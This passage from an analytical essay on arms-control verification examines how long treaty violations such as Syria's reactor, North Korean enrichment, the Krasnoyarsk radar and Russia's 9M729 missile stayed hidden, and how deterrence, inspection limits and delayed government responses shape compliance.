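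Kelly reported that North Korea had admitted the programme, though Froscher calls the acknowledgement ambiguous. *Did North Korea Cheat?* is more sceptical and warns against acting on a worst-case assessment based on "limited, inconclusive intelligence". The date when Washington became sure is therefore less certain here than in the other cases.

North Korea had not yet made a uranium bomb. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, as soon as mid-decade. A month later the agency said that a first uranium bomb was likely to be possible in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). On these estimates, the United States found the violation about two years before North Korea could have produced a weapon from it.

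### Syria's reactor

Syria had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to report its nuclear facilities to the IAEA. In 2001 it probably began to build one in its eastern desert that it did not report, with North Korean help. The U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) sets out what Washington knew at each stage:

- In 2001 it learned that North Korean nuclear organisations were cooperating with senior Syrian officials, probably since 1997.
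- In 2003 it judged that this cooperation was probably nuclear, but did not know where the work was.
- In 2005 it received indications that the project was in the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts searched satellite pictures and found a large building near the Euphrates, but could not tell from outside what it was for.
- In spring 2007 it obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building, that showed a reactor under construction.

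Israel had its own suspicions from 2004, according to The JC's *Operation Orchard* (2018). TWZ's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* credits Israeli agents with the photographs. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor building on 6 September 2007. The reactor had stayed hidden for about six years, and for the last four American intelligence had thought something nuclear was going on.

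Syria was weeks or months from being able to switch the reactor on, but it had produced no plutonium, and American officials knew of no plant nearby that could extract any. The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They also believed it was for weapons, but with low confidence, because they had found no other parts of a weapons programme.

Washington waited until April 2008 to publish its evidence of the Syrian reactor because it feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate against Israel. Syria refused the IAEA access to the bombed site that year (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The agency could not confirm details of the reactor's cooling system until August 2026, after a new Syrian government had let it excavate.

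Syria's new government also wrote to the IAEA in July about an undeclared site, where inspectors broke through walls and found around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor* reports that 55 tonnes of it had already been made into fuel rods. When a reporter asked American officials in 2008 where Syria would get its uranium, they had nothing they could share. If the rods were meant for the reactor, they probably stayed hidden for nearly two decades after it was destroyed.

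### How the periods compare

The table adds two cases, Iraq's secret uranium enrichment before the 1991 Gulf War and Iran's before 2002. Hidden time runs from the start of the violation, or from the treaty's entry into force if that came later, until another government or an inspectorate was sure the violation had occurred.

| Violation | Began | First suspected | Sure | What settled it | Gained by then | Hidden for |
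|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, forces above the Versailles limits | 1920 | 1920 | December 1924 | Inspection | General staff, trained reserves, surplus arms | 5 years |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | March 1975 | 1979 | October 1989 | Defector | Very large programme, including smallpox and plague | 14.5 years |
| North Korea, uranium enrichment | About 1998 | 1998 | Summer 2002 | Intelligence, largely on purchases | Plant under construction | 4 years |
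| Syria, reactor | 2001 | 2003 | Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside | Reactor almost ready, no plutonium | 6 years |
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1980s | 1991 | Inspection after a lost war | Large programme, no bomb | 9 years |
| Iran, uranium enrichment | 1985 | By the early 1990s | 2002–2003 | Exile group, then inspection | Plant under construction | 17 years |

The hidden periods range from four to seventeen years, with a median of seven and a half. In the year-by-year model, with a discount factor of 0.9, a violation that would stay hidden for four years is deterred if it is worth no more than 5.4 a year to the cheater, compared with 2.5 for complying. That limit falls to 3.7 if the violation would stay hidden for seven and a half years, and to 2.8 for seventeen years.

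The figures look worse for a state that must find a breakout before a deadline. The six periods average a little over nine years. If evidence turned up at random at that rate, a state with a twelve-month response window would have only about a 10% chance of finding a violation in time, compared with the 32% needed to deter cheating in the basic example. It would need a window of about three and a half years to reach 32%.

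But outsiders usually suspected a violation before they could prove it. In the four cases above, they suspected something within about four years, and roughly three-quarters of the hidden time passed between suspicion and proof.

Governments have good reason to wait for proof. In 1998 the US Defense Intelligence Agency identified a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri as a secret copy of North Korea's plutonium plant. After months of talks, North Korea let American inspectors in the next year in exchange for 400,000 tons of food aid. The inspectors found neither a reactor nor a plutonium plant. Froscher thinks the agency's firm belief that North Korea would cheat probably contributed to the mistake. That belief was largely right, since North Korea was by then probably working on enrichment, but the agency had the wrong site and the wrong technology. If the United States had left the Agreed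 Framework over Kumchang-ri, it would have done so because of a false accusation.

A government that suspects a violation can privately point satellites at a region, look for defectors, or prepare its own forces before it has proof. If it does, the years between suspicion and proof are less dangerous than years in which it suspects nothing.

### Violations that left no record

All six violations in the table came to light, so they cannot show how long a typical violation stays hidden. If six more had each stayed hidden for over seventeen years and were still undiscovered, the median of the twelve would be more than seventeen years instead of seven and a half.

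There is some reason to think such violations exist. The Allies knew Germany was cheating and had inspectors in the country, but still missed the tank designs. The IAEA learned of Syria's uranium because the Assad government fell, and saw the full size of Iraq's nuclear programme because Iraq lost a war. Froscher writes that the agency was "stunned" by what it found in Iraq. Israel had strong reason to watch its neighbours closely, but failed to detect Libya's nuclear programme before Libya gave it up in 2003.

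The table also leaves out violations that monitoring deterred. A government that expected inspectors to catch it within six months would probably not have started, so most of the recorded cases involve governments that thought they could hide the violation or tolerate being caught. Detection may be much faster for the kinds of cheating that states no longer try.

Koch and colleagues conclude from four histories of cheating that deterring a determined violator is "difficult – and perhaps nearly impossible". They concede that their sample might seem skewed, since every case involves violations, but reply that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. That rarity does not show that deterrence is difficult, because an agreement that deterred dozens of violations and failed to deter one would still count as violated. Estimating how often monitoring deters cheating would require knowing how many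 governments considered cheating and decided against it, and governments seldom leave records of that.

### What the long-hidden violations had in common

Projects with few participants did not stay secret longest in the comparison between countries, although one would expect them to. The Soviet programme employed about 65,000 people and stayed secret more than twice as long as Syria's single reactor. But few of the 65,000 knew much beyond their own work, so far fewer could have exposed the whole programme. Pasechnik, who ran an institute, was the first high-level defector.

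Within a single country, smaller violations seem to stay hidden longer. A team of tank designers stayed hidden when a general staff did not, and a store of uranium stayed hidden longer than the reactor it was apparently meant for. The Soviet Union's illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk was far too large to hide.

Civilian cover probably did more than small size to keep violations hidden. Smithson explains that laboratories and fermenters for medicine or food can also serve a weapons programme. Smithson adds that such buildings show few signs of their purpose from outside, and that even a visitor inside has trouble telling the difference. German aviation in the 1920s had the same advantage, because pilots and aircraft factories have obvious peaceful uses. Syria's reactor had much less cover, because it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. Once American officials had photographs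 of the inside, they could find no convincing peaceful explanation for it.

Secret programmes tended to be easier for other governments to notice when they involved dealings with foreigners. American analysts detected North Korea's programme through its purchases and Syria's through its North Korean visitors, whereas the Soviet programme relied mainly on domestic resources. But Iran also bought centrifuge technology abroad, and its violations stayed hidden longer than any others in the table.

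Inspections were of limited help in finding secret violations because inspectors mostly went to sites the inspected state had declared. The IAEA visited declared nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran while secret work went on elsewhere. Froscher describes the same problem in North Korea after 1994. While inspectors watched Yongbyon, American intelligence had to search the rest of the country for activities that might not exist, which he calls "a fundamentally different and more difficult challenge" than watching a known plant.

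## How large must a hidden advantage be to matter?

A violation can stay hidden for ten years and still do the other side little harm if it is small compared with the forces both sides may keep. Suppose one side secretly keeps 50 more nuclear warheads than a treaty allows. New START let the United States and Russia deploy 1,550 long-range warheads each, so 50 more would have added about 3% to one side's force. Under a limit of 100, they would add 50%. Under a complete ban, the violator would have 50 warheads and the other side would have none.

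The percentages do not show what A could do with the extra warheads. The most dangerous use would be a surprise attack on B's warheads, to stop B from striking back. Suppose each of B's warheads sits on its own protected missile, one attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying a missile, and A attacks with all its warheads.

| Limit on each side | B's surviving warheads if A kept to the limit | B's surviving warheads if A hid 50 | Hidden warheads A would need to leave B with 10 |
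|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 775 | 763 | 9,840 |
| 100 | 50 | 38 | 240 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Under the limits of 1,550 and 100, the hidden stock destroys 12 or 13 more of B's warheads. At 1,550 this makes no difference, because B still has over 700. At 100, B has 38 left, enough to destroy most of A's large cities, so A probably still wouldn't dare to attack. But at that limit A would need only 240 hidden warheads to cut B's surviving warheads to ten, while at 1,550 it would need almost 10,000, which no state could hide. Under the ban, B has nothing to strike back with, and A could threaten its cities with five warheads almost as well as with 50.

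How B protects its weapons can matter more than the limit. If B kept its 100 warheads at ten airfields, A could almost certainly destroy them all without cheating, by aiming ten of its legal warheads at each airfield.

### Deeper cuts need closer inspection

In a 1960 article in *Daedalus*, Jerome Wiesner, who ran an electronics laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and advised the White House on science, based a disarmament plan on this relationship. He wanted to reconcile two fears. Soviet leaders, who relied on secrecy to protect their bases from stronger American nuclear forces, feared that inspectors would spy. Western governments feared that the Soviet Union would use that secrecy to build a decisive missile force.

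Wiesner proposed matching the size of permitted forces to the quality of inspection. A state would need fewer missiles to be safe if its rival could hide fewer. The two sides could therefore start with a few hundred missiles each and modest inspection, then cut further as inspectors gained access and experience.

In Wiesner's example, each side has 200 missiles in underground concrete launchers. An attacker would need 1,000 missiles, 800 more than the limit, to have a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. Wiesner thought that inspectors could easily notice such a build-up, but he warned that these estimates depend heavily on the missiles' accuracy. His figures imply that each missile has roughly an even chance of destroying its target. If that chance were 90%, about 110 hidden missiles would be enough to leave ten survivors on average. A violation that was harmless when the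 states signed the treaty can therefore become dangerous as missiles improve.

A complete ban would demand far more of the inspectors. Wiesner estimated that inspectors using physical evidence of past production would remain uncertain about the equivalent of 50 to 500 large nuclear weapons. He therefore wanted both sides to keep a small deterrent until they had much more confidence in inspection. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* similarly states that a limit should be high enough that any violation large enough to overwhelm the permitted force would be too large to hide.

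Large violations are also easier to find by sampling, because inspectors need to find only one hidden missile to expose the cheating. If A scattered 50 missiles around the country and inspectors searched a random 5% of it, they would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. With five missiles, the chance would be 23%. (If A put all 50 in one depot, it would be only 5%.)

Wiesner expected some of the difficulty of inspection to disappear as forces shrank, because states with few weapons would have few military secrets to protect and could admit more inspectors. This seems right for honest states, but a state with a hidden stock of weapons would have more to protect after its rival disarmed than before.

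### Militarily significant violations

American governments turned the same reasoning into a test for treaties. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was "adequately verifiable" if the United States would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time to respond effectively. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, argued that this put Moscow in a "double bind", because it could hide only violations too small to be worth the political risk, and the United States would discover in time any that were large enough to matter. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The politics of verification* favours this approach because it directs the debate towards military consequences.

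Reagan's officials replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. They also wanted to catch violations that posed no military risk but might need a political response. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the two standards turned out to be similar when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

The first big test was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Paul Nitze, who had advised Reagan on arms control, told senators that he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some indication if the Soviet Union deployed a militarily meaningful force. The treaty covered only this class of missile. Both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons,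 so neither could disarm the other with a few hidden missiles. The total ban also simplified inspection, since a single missile would prove a violation.

Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, ten years after the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the last of the missiles it banned (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and equipped several battalions with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States began raising the matter in 2013. Although the battalions added little to Russia's arsenal, the violation led the United States to leave the treaty in 2019, which ended the agreement.

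The 1991 START treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992), American agencies could count heavy bombers and missiles in silos and on submarines with virtual certainty, but were much less sure about mobile missiles in storage. The director of central intelligence judged only that the Soviet Union had not run a large programme to store "several hundred or more" undeclared missiles. American negotiators had asked to monitor the plants that made the rocket motors, but dropped the request in return for Soviet concessions on American bombers.

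Three hundred uncounted single-warhead missiles would add 5% to a force of 6,000 warheads but would quadruple a force of 100.

START also reduced the number of things that inspectors had to count. The Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize* explains that Cold War negotiators assigned each missile or bomber a default number of weapons, based on the most it could carry. A state gained nothing by secretly filling a missile that already counted as full. But START let some missiles count as carrying fewer warheads than they could hold, so each side could also make ten inspections a year to check the other's loads.

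Officials called START effectively verifiable despite the gaps, largely because they thought Russia was neither able nor inclined to cheat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence agreed, but wrote that the same gaps would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union were still united and aggressive. Koch and colleagues think it is foolhardy to relax verification because relations have improved, since relations can worsen again while the treaty is in force. In *Verification After the New START Treaty*, Smith (2020) considers the checks in New START far less effective than those in START, and wants any future agreement to rule out a rapid breakout.

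Some critics objected to the idea of an acceptable violation. They argued that Moscow would use small violations to test American resolve, and that a government which let them pass would lose its authority to object to large ones. One senator asked Brown whether his wife would be content to hear that he had been "adequately faithful", and Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. Other critics didn't believe that monitoring could provide reassurance. They often said "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden", which SIPRI points out is true by definition.

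A more practical objection is that violations can be militarily small and still sound alarming. One proposed ban on making new bomb material would have counted as adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to 10% of the American stockpile over ten years. A cheater could have hidden 1% a year, enough for at least 1,000 warheads by SIPRI's estimate. Brown thought a president who accepted this standard would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

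Many of these disputes are about what a lead in nuclear weapons is good for. If the weapons only deter a nuclear attack, B can ignore A's extra 50 as long as enough of its own would survive. If a larger arsenal helps a government get its way in a crisis, even a modest surplus may matter. When the Senate considered START, the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that hidden missiles would have little military significance but declined to say how many would be significant. The Senate committee would have preferred them to set a figure before the intelligence agencies published their cheating scenarios. The lack of a figure is probably the standard's most serious weakness, because it lets officials call almost any violation insignificant after they find it.

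### From kilograms to months

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the violation that matters most is making a first bomb. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out a state making one. That amount is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction). These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing. A skilled designer could use less, since the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

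Each kind of material also has a timeliness goal, which is how soon inspectors should discover that a significant quantity is missing. The goal is shorter for material that needs less work to become a bomb: one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late, since plutonium metal can become bomb parts in seven days.

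Small errors in large plants cause the low-numbers problem again. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1% would amount to 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

### Iran's breakout time

Breakout time applies this reasoning to a whole country. In the debate over Iran, it usually meant the time Iran would need to make one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, about 28 kg at 90% enrichment.

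Iran hid its enrichment plant at Natanz until 2002. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed a second plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. If fed low-enriched uranium, that many centrifuges could make enough material for one or two bombs a year, but they were far too few to fuel a power station. IAEA inspectors later found traces of uranium at other undeclared places. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of them had belonged to a secret nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

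In July 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. American officials thought Iran could break out in two to three months at the time, and they wanted to extend this to at least a year. Breakout time depends on how much work it takes to enrich the uranium, measured in separative work units (SWU), and how much of that work Iran's centrifuges can do in a year.

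Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb goes into the first few per cent of enrichment. Making enough for one bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units if you start from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 if you start from uranium already enriched to 3.67%. The Iran nuclear deal therefore limited the stock of enriched uranium as well as the number of centrifuges. Iran could run up to 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at Natanz and keep up to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium in gas form, about a quarter of what it would need for a bomb. It would have to make the rest from natural uranium.

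The rough figures below assume that each old centrifuge does 0.85 SWU a year. The last row combines the centrifuges allowed under the deal with the more highly enriched stock that Iran built up later.

| Starting point | Work for one bomb | Work done per year | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal: ample 3.67% uranium, 10,000 centrifuges | 1,460 SWU | 8,500 SWU | 2 months |
| Under the deal: 300 kg stock, 5,060 centrifuges | 4,400 SWU | 4,300 SWU | 12 months |
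| Ample 60% uranium, 5,060 centrifuges | 105 SWU | 4,300 SWU | 9 days |

The one-year figure left out the time to turn the uranium into a working bomb, which could take many more months. Critics of the deal replied that a state can do that work in small, hidden workshops, so producing the uranium might be the last step inspectors could detect. Iran kept about 1,000 faster centrifuges in storage. If it could have reinstalled them quickly, its breakout time would have fallen to six or seven months.

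The calculation also assumed that Iran would use plants the inspectors knew about. If Iran had rushed to enrich uranium for a bomb at Natanz, inspectors would probably have noticed within days or weeks, leaving most of the year for a response. At a secret plant, as Fordow once was, Iran could have worked for much of that year before anyone noticed. To make this harder, the deal let inspectors monitor centrifuge workshops for 20 years and uranium supplies for 25, and set a limit of 24 days on the procedure for resolving disputes over access to suspicious sites.

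The expiry dates are the hardest part to defend by the deal's own standard. Limits on centrifuges were to loosen after ten years, and the cap on the uranium stockpile was to end after fifteen. President Obama conceded that by years 13 to 15, breakout time would have shrunk almost to zero. His defenders could reply that Iran would otherwise have reached that point much sooner.

The deal did not last long enough to test this. The United States left in 2018, and from 2019 Iran openly exceeded one limit after another. It began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kg at that level, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. American military intelligence estimated that its breakout time was probably less than a week. Iran announced these steps and inspectors measured most of the results, so none of this was cheating.

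Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan nine days later. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of United Nations sanctions, which took effect in September. By November, the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% for five months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in late February 2026.

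The attacks destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left inspectors unsure where the uranium was. A hidden set of 174 advanced centrifuges, each doing perhaps 5 SWU a year, would need about six years to make enough uranium for a bomb from natural uranium, but about six weeks if it started with 60% uranium.

### Which advantages are most dangerous?

Some advantages build up gradually. Each missile above a limit of 1,550 helps the cheater a little, and the rival loses a little for every year it fails to notice. Because the yearly gain is small, even slow detection can deter this kind of cheating. Once the rival discovers the extra missiles, it can also make up most of its loss by building its own.

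A state gains most of the advantage of a first nuclear bomb only when it has enough material and a working device. Syria's reactor had given it no weapon after six years of work. A rival can therefore prevent the whole gain even if it discovers the project shortly before completion, provided there is still time to act. But a state can do much of the work legally or openly and keep only the last step secret. Inspectors then have weeks rather than years to detect the secret work.

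Crossing such a threshold does not always give a state a decisive advantage. A first Iranian bomb would have made Israel and the United States much more cautious about attacking, but Iran could not have used it to disarm either of them. But a state with the world's only 50 warheads could threaten to destroy any factory where its rival tried to rebuild its arsenal. A lasting lead in AI might allow something similar.

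In 1960, Western governments feared that after complete disarmament one state could build a dangerous nuclear force before the others recovered, so they wanted an international force in place first. According to Wiesner, the Soviets replied that no state could build a very large hidden force before the others found out and responded. That is reassuring if a violation has to be very large to matter, but when neither side has any weapons, a smaller one can matter too.

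Agreements are therefore most fragile when a small violation gives the cheater something it can use before its rival recovers. Better inspection helps, and so does faster recovery. If B needs six months to rebuild its first ten warheads, A has that long to make demands or attack, but A's monopoly is worth much less if B needs only a week. Wiesner suggested putting surplus weapons in internationally supervised depots before destroying them, so that their owners could take them back if the agreement failed. However, the depots would also let a state that wanted to break out rearm just as quickly.

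## What does a state do once it finds a violation?

The ability to rearm quickly protects a state only if its government decides to use it. The calculations so far assumed that B starts to race as soon as it discovers A's violation. Fred Ikle, a Rand strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators took such a response too much for granted, worrying about how to detect violations but giving little thought to what they would do next. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1961 that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

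### What a violator has to fear

Ikle considered four consequences of being caught: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the earlier balance, and measures that go further.

Fred Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), he saw some use in political and economic sanctions, but thought they would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one. He also doubted that sanctions would last, because the injured government might have long-term policies that mattered more to it than a violation it could no longer prevent.

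Restoring the military balance means building the forces the injured state would have had without the agreement. Ikle thought this was also a weak deterrent, because a violator gains if it goes undetected and, if caught, ends up no worse off than if there had never been an agreement.

The threat of a race is weaker when the agreement is worth less to the violator. With the payoffs used so far, A loses 1.5 if its cheating leads to a race, so the threat deters it fairly well. If A gets only 1.2 from complying instead of 2.5, it loses just 0.2 when caught, and B needs a 91% chance of timely detection to deter it, up from 32%.

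Ikle therefore wanted responses that would leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed. If B's response left this less satisfied A with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0, the required chance of detection would fall from 91% to 63%. He warned that such responses require a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which must spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms competition.

### When the threat is credible

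A will expect B to respond only if responding is better for B than doing nothing. In the running example, responding is better because B gets 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while A breaks out. But this 0.4 margin could easily disappear. If racing reduced B's payoff by 1.3 instead of 0.8, B would get 0.5 from a race and would rather wait. B would also rather wait if it thought a race carried a 55% risk of catastrophe instead of 40%.

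If A is sure that B will wait, A gets 3.2 whether or not B discovers the violation. No amount of monitoring will then deter A, and A has little reason to hide the violation. If A thinks B would respond half the time, B needs a 64% chance of timely detection to deter A, twice the usual threshold. If A thinks the chance of a response is below 32%, even certain detection won't deter it.

A threat to punish a violator with more than a race is harder to make credible. If the extra punishment lowered B's payoff by another 0.5, B would end up with 0.5, less than it would get from racing alone or from doing nothing. Likewise, a threat to bomb a rival's factories or data centres is credible only if the state making it would do better by carrying it out than by racing alone or doing nothing. Ikle hoped that a violation would itself remove the injured state's doubts about the violator's intentions and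 so make a larger defence effort seem worthwhile.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles, so that each stayed exposed to retaliation. The large radars such a defence needs take five to seven years to build, longer than any other part. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward.

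In July 1983 American intelligence found a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Soviet officials could not hide the radar, which had two buildings, one planned to be 270 feet tall, so they hid its purpose. They said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, though it could not detect objects directly overhead. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty.

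Former Soviet officials say that a legal site further north, on permafrost, would have been too difficult and expensive. Koch and colleagues report that Moscow expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and treat it as a minor technical violation. This is very close to the case Ikle described, in which the violator thinks detection is almost certain but goes ahead because it does not expect a strong response.

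The United States raised the issue of the radar privately with the Soviet Union within a few months. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 he dropped the qualification. In May 1986 he responded to Soviet violations in general by announcing that the United States would stop observing the limits in SALT II, a 1979 treaty it had never ratified, and would speed up work on a new cruise missile. But he also promised not to deploy more long-range missiles and bombers than the Soviet Union, and none of the measures was aimed at the radar.

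Reagan's main diplomatic threat did not last. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later he signed the INF Treaty. American officials renewed the threat in 1988, declaring new nuclear agreements "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

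By then Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a treaty to cut long-range weapons, as Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). The Soviet Union stopped building the Krasnoyarsk radar in October 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to dismantle it without conditions, and his foreign minister admitted the violation the next month.

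Koch and colleagues, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, give most of the credit to American persistence. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, from the same institute, credits political change in Moscow and thinks American pressure mattered little. Neither explanation seems enough alone. Gorbachev took office in March 1985 and spent four years looking for a bargain, at one point offering to stop work if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain. His predecessors had faced the same American demand and ignored it. The pressure probably worked on Gorbachev because he wanted something the United States could withhold.

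### The 9M729 missile

Russia began testing the 9M729 missile in 2008, about seven years after the INF Treaty's inspections ended. The treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles started at a range of 500 km, but states could still test missiles meant for ships or aircraft over longer distances from a fixed launcher on land.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence explained in 2018 how Russia had used this exception. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 km. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at ranges under 500 km. Either set of tests could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia was also testing permitted missiles at the same site, and probably expected them to help hide the violation.

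The Obama administration decided by the end of 2011 that Russia's tests were a compliance concern, according to Arms Control Today. It told Congress around then but did not raise the matter with Russia until May 2013. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia* reports that in January 2014 the State Department confirmed it had discussed a possible violation with Russia and NATO allies but had not reached a conclusion. The department formally accused Russia that July.

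Russia denied the violation and kept working on the missile. By October 2016 it was making more of the missiles than a test programme would need, according to reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The United States waited until late 2017 to name the missile in public. In February 2019 the Trump administration announced that it would leave the treaty, and it left in August.

The table compares the two cases. The times in brackets run from the first evidence.

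| Step | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | July 1983 | 2008 |
| Raised in private | Late 1983 (a few months) | May 2013 (about 5 years) |
| Public accusation | January 1984 (6 months) | July 2014 (about 6 years) |
| Main response | May 1986 (nearly 3 years) | February 2019 (over 10 years) |
| Result | Promise to dismantle, September 1989 (6 years) | End of the treaty, August 2019 (over 10 years) |

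The longer a state takes to decide, the less time it has left to respond. With only twelve months to respond usefully, the United States would have been too late in both cases. It had time to be slow about the radar, which was years from completion and would have been of limited use without the rest of a missile defence. But Russia went from first testing the 9M729 to deploying battalions of it while the United States was still trying to persuade it to return to compliance.

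It is also unclear how much the American withdrawal hurt Russia. Krepon speculates that Russian generals had never accepted Gorbachev's concessions in the INF Treaty and wanted these missiles back. If so, the end of the treaty hardly punished Russia. Russia could have withdrawn openly, but cheating let it develop the missile while the treaty still restrained the United States, and then share the blame for the treaty's collapse.

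### Why governments wait

Some of the delay over the 9M729 may have come from real doubt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests two explanations for the six years the United States took to accuse Russia. The intelligence agencies may have argued at length about what the missile could do, or the early tests may have flown the missile less than 500 km, in which case there was no violation to find until about 2012 or 2013.

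A government must also convince its allies, whose help it may need to impose sanctions. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to persuade American allies of its "Yellow Rain" charge that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many allies concluded that they could not rely on American evidence. He adds that some of them presumably find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. States that a violation does not threaten have especially little reason to act. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

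A government with proof of a violation may be unable to show it, because publishing a photograph or an intercepted message can reveal how it was obtained, and the violator can then cut off the source. When the United States accused Russia in 2014, it gave no evidence and no details of the missile, and Russia complained about this, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014).

Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international body can help if it can use secret intelligence without disclosing it. They find that after the IAEA improved its protection of secret intelligence, states shared more of it with the agency and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. But the states with the best intelligence gain some quiet influence over the agency, and the public learns less.

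Sometimes a government keeps another state's violation secret because it thinks exposure would do more harm. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, an earlier study by Carnegie and Carson, models a violator, an enforcer that knows of the violation, and a third state that does not. If the enforcer reveals the violation, the third state may break the rules too, either to defend itself or because it concludes that violations are common and carry little stigma. In the model, the enforcer does best to reveal the violation unless it cannot make the violator stop and the third state would respond by breaking the rules too.

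They tested this on thirteen secret nuclear weapons programmes. The United States concealed what it knew about five of them: those of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. In each case, American officials doubted that they could stop the programme and feared that other states would respond with their own. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of Israel's weapons in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Most of the five had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so they were not cheating on it, but the same reasoning would apply to a member.

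In the two-player example, this enforcer is like a B that prefers S to R, because it would rather live with one violator than have everyone race. Concealment also works only while other states are unsure. In a version of Carnegie and Carson's model where every state knows the others' motives, the third state works out that a violation has happened, so hiding it achieves nothing. States that know an enforcer sometimes hides violations also have less reason to be reassured when it reports none.

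### Do violations make agreements worthless?

Dodge believes that Western governments habitually excuse violations because leaders who have told voters that a treaty makes them safer do not want to admit that it has failed. One of her examples is the battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany declared at 35,000 tons but which actually displaced 41,700. A senior British naval planner, who had helped negotiate the naval treaty with Germany, said the main safeguard against violations was the good faith of the signatories. The British did not fully accept the true figure until well after they had sunk the ship.

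She concludes that the United States would probably be more secure without arms control treaties of the kind it has usually signed. Her cases are good evidence that democracies respond slowly, but weaker evidence for giving up treaties, because whether to give them up depends on what rivals would have built without limits, which is much harder to know. The radar also doesn't fit her argument well, since American officials complained about it for six years and the Soviet Union did take it down.

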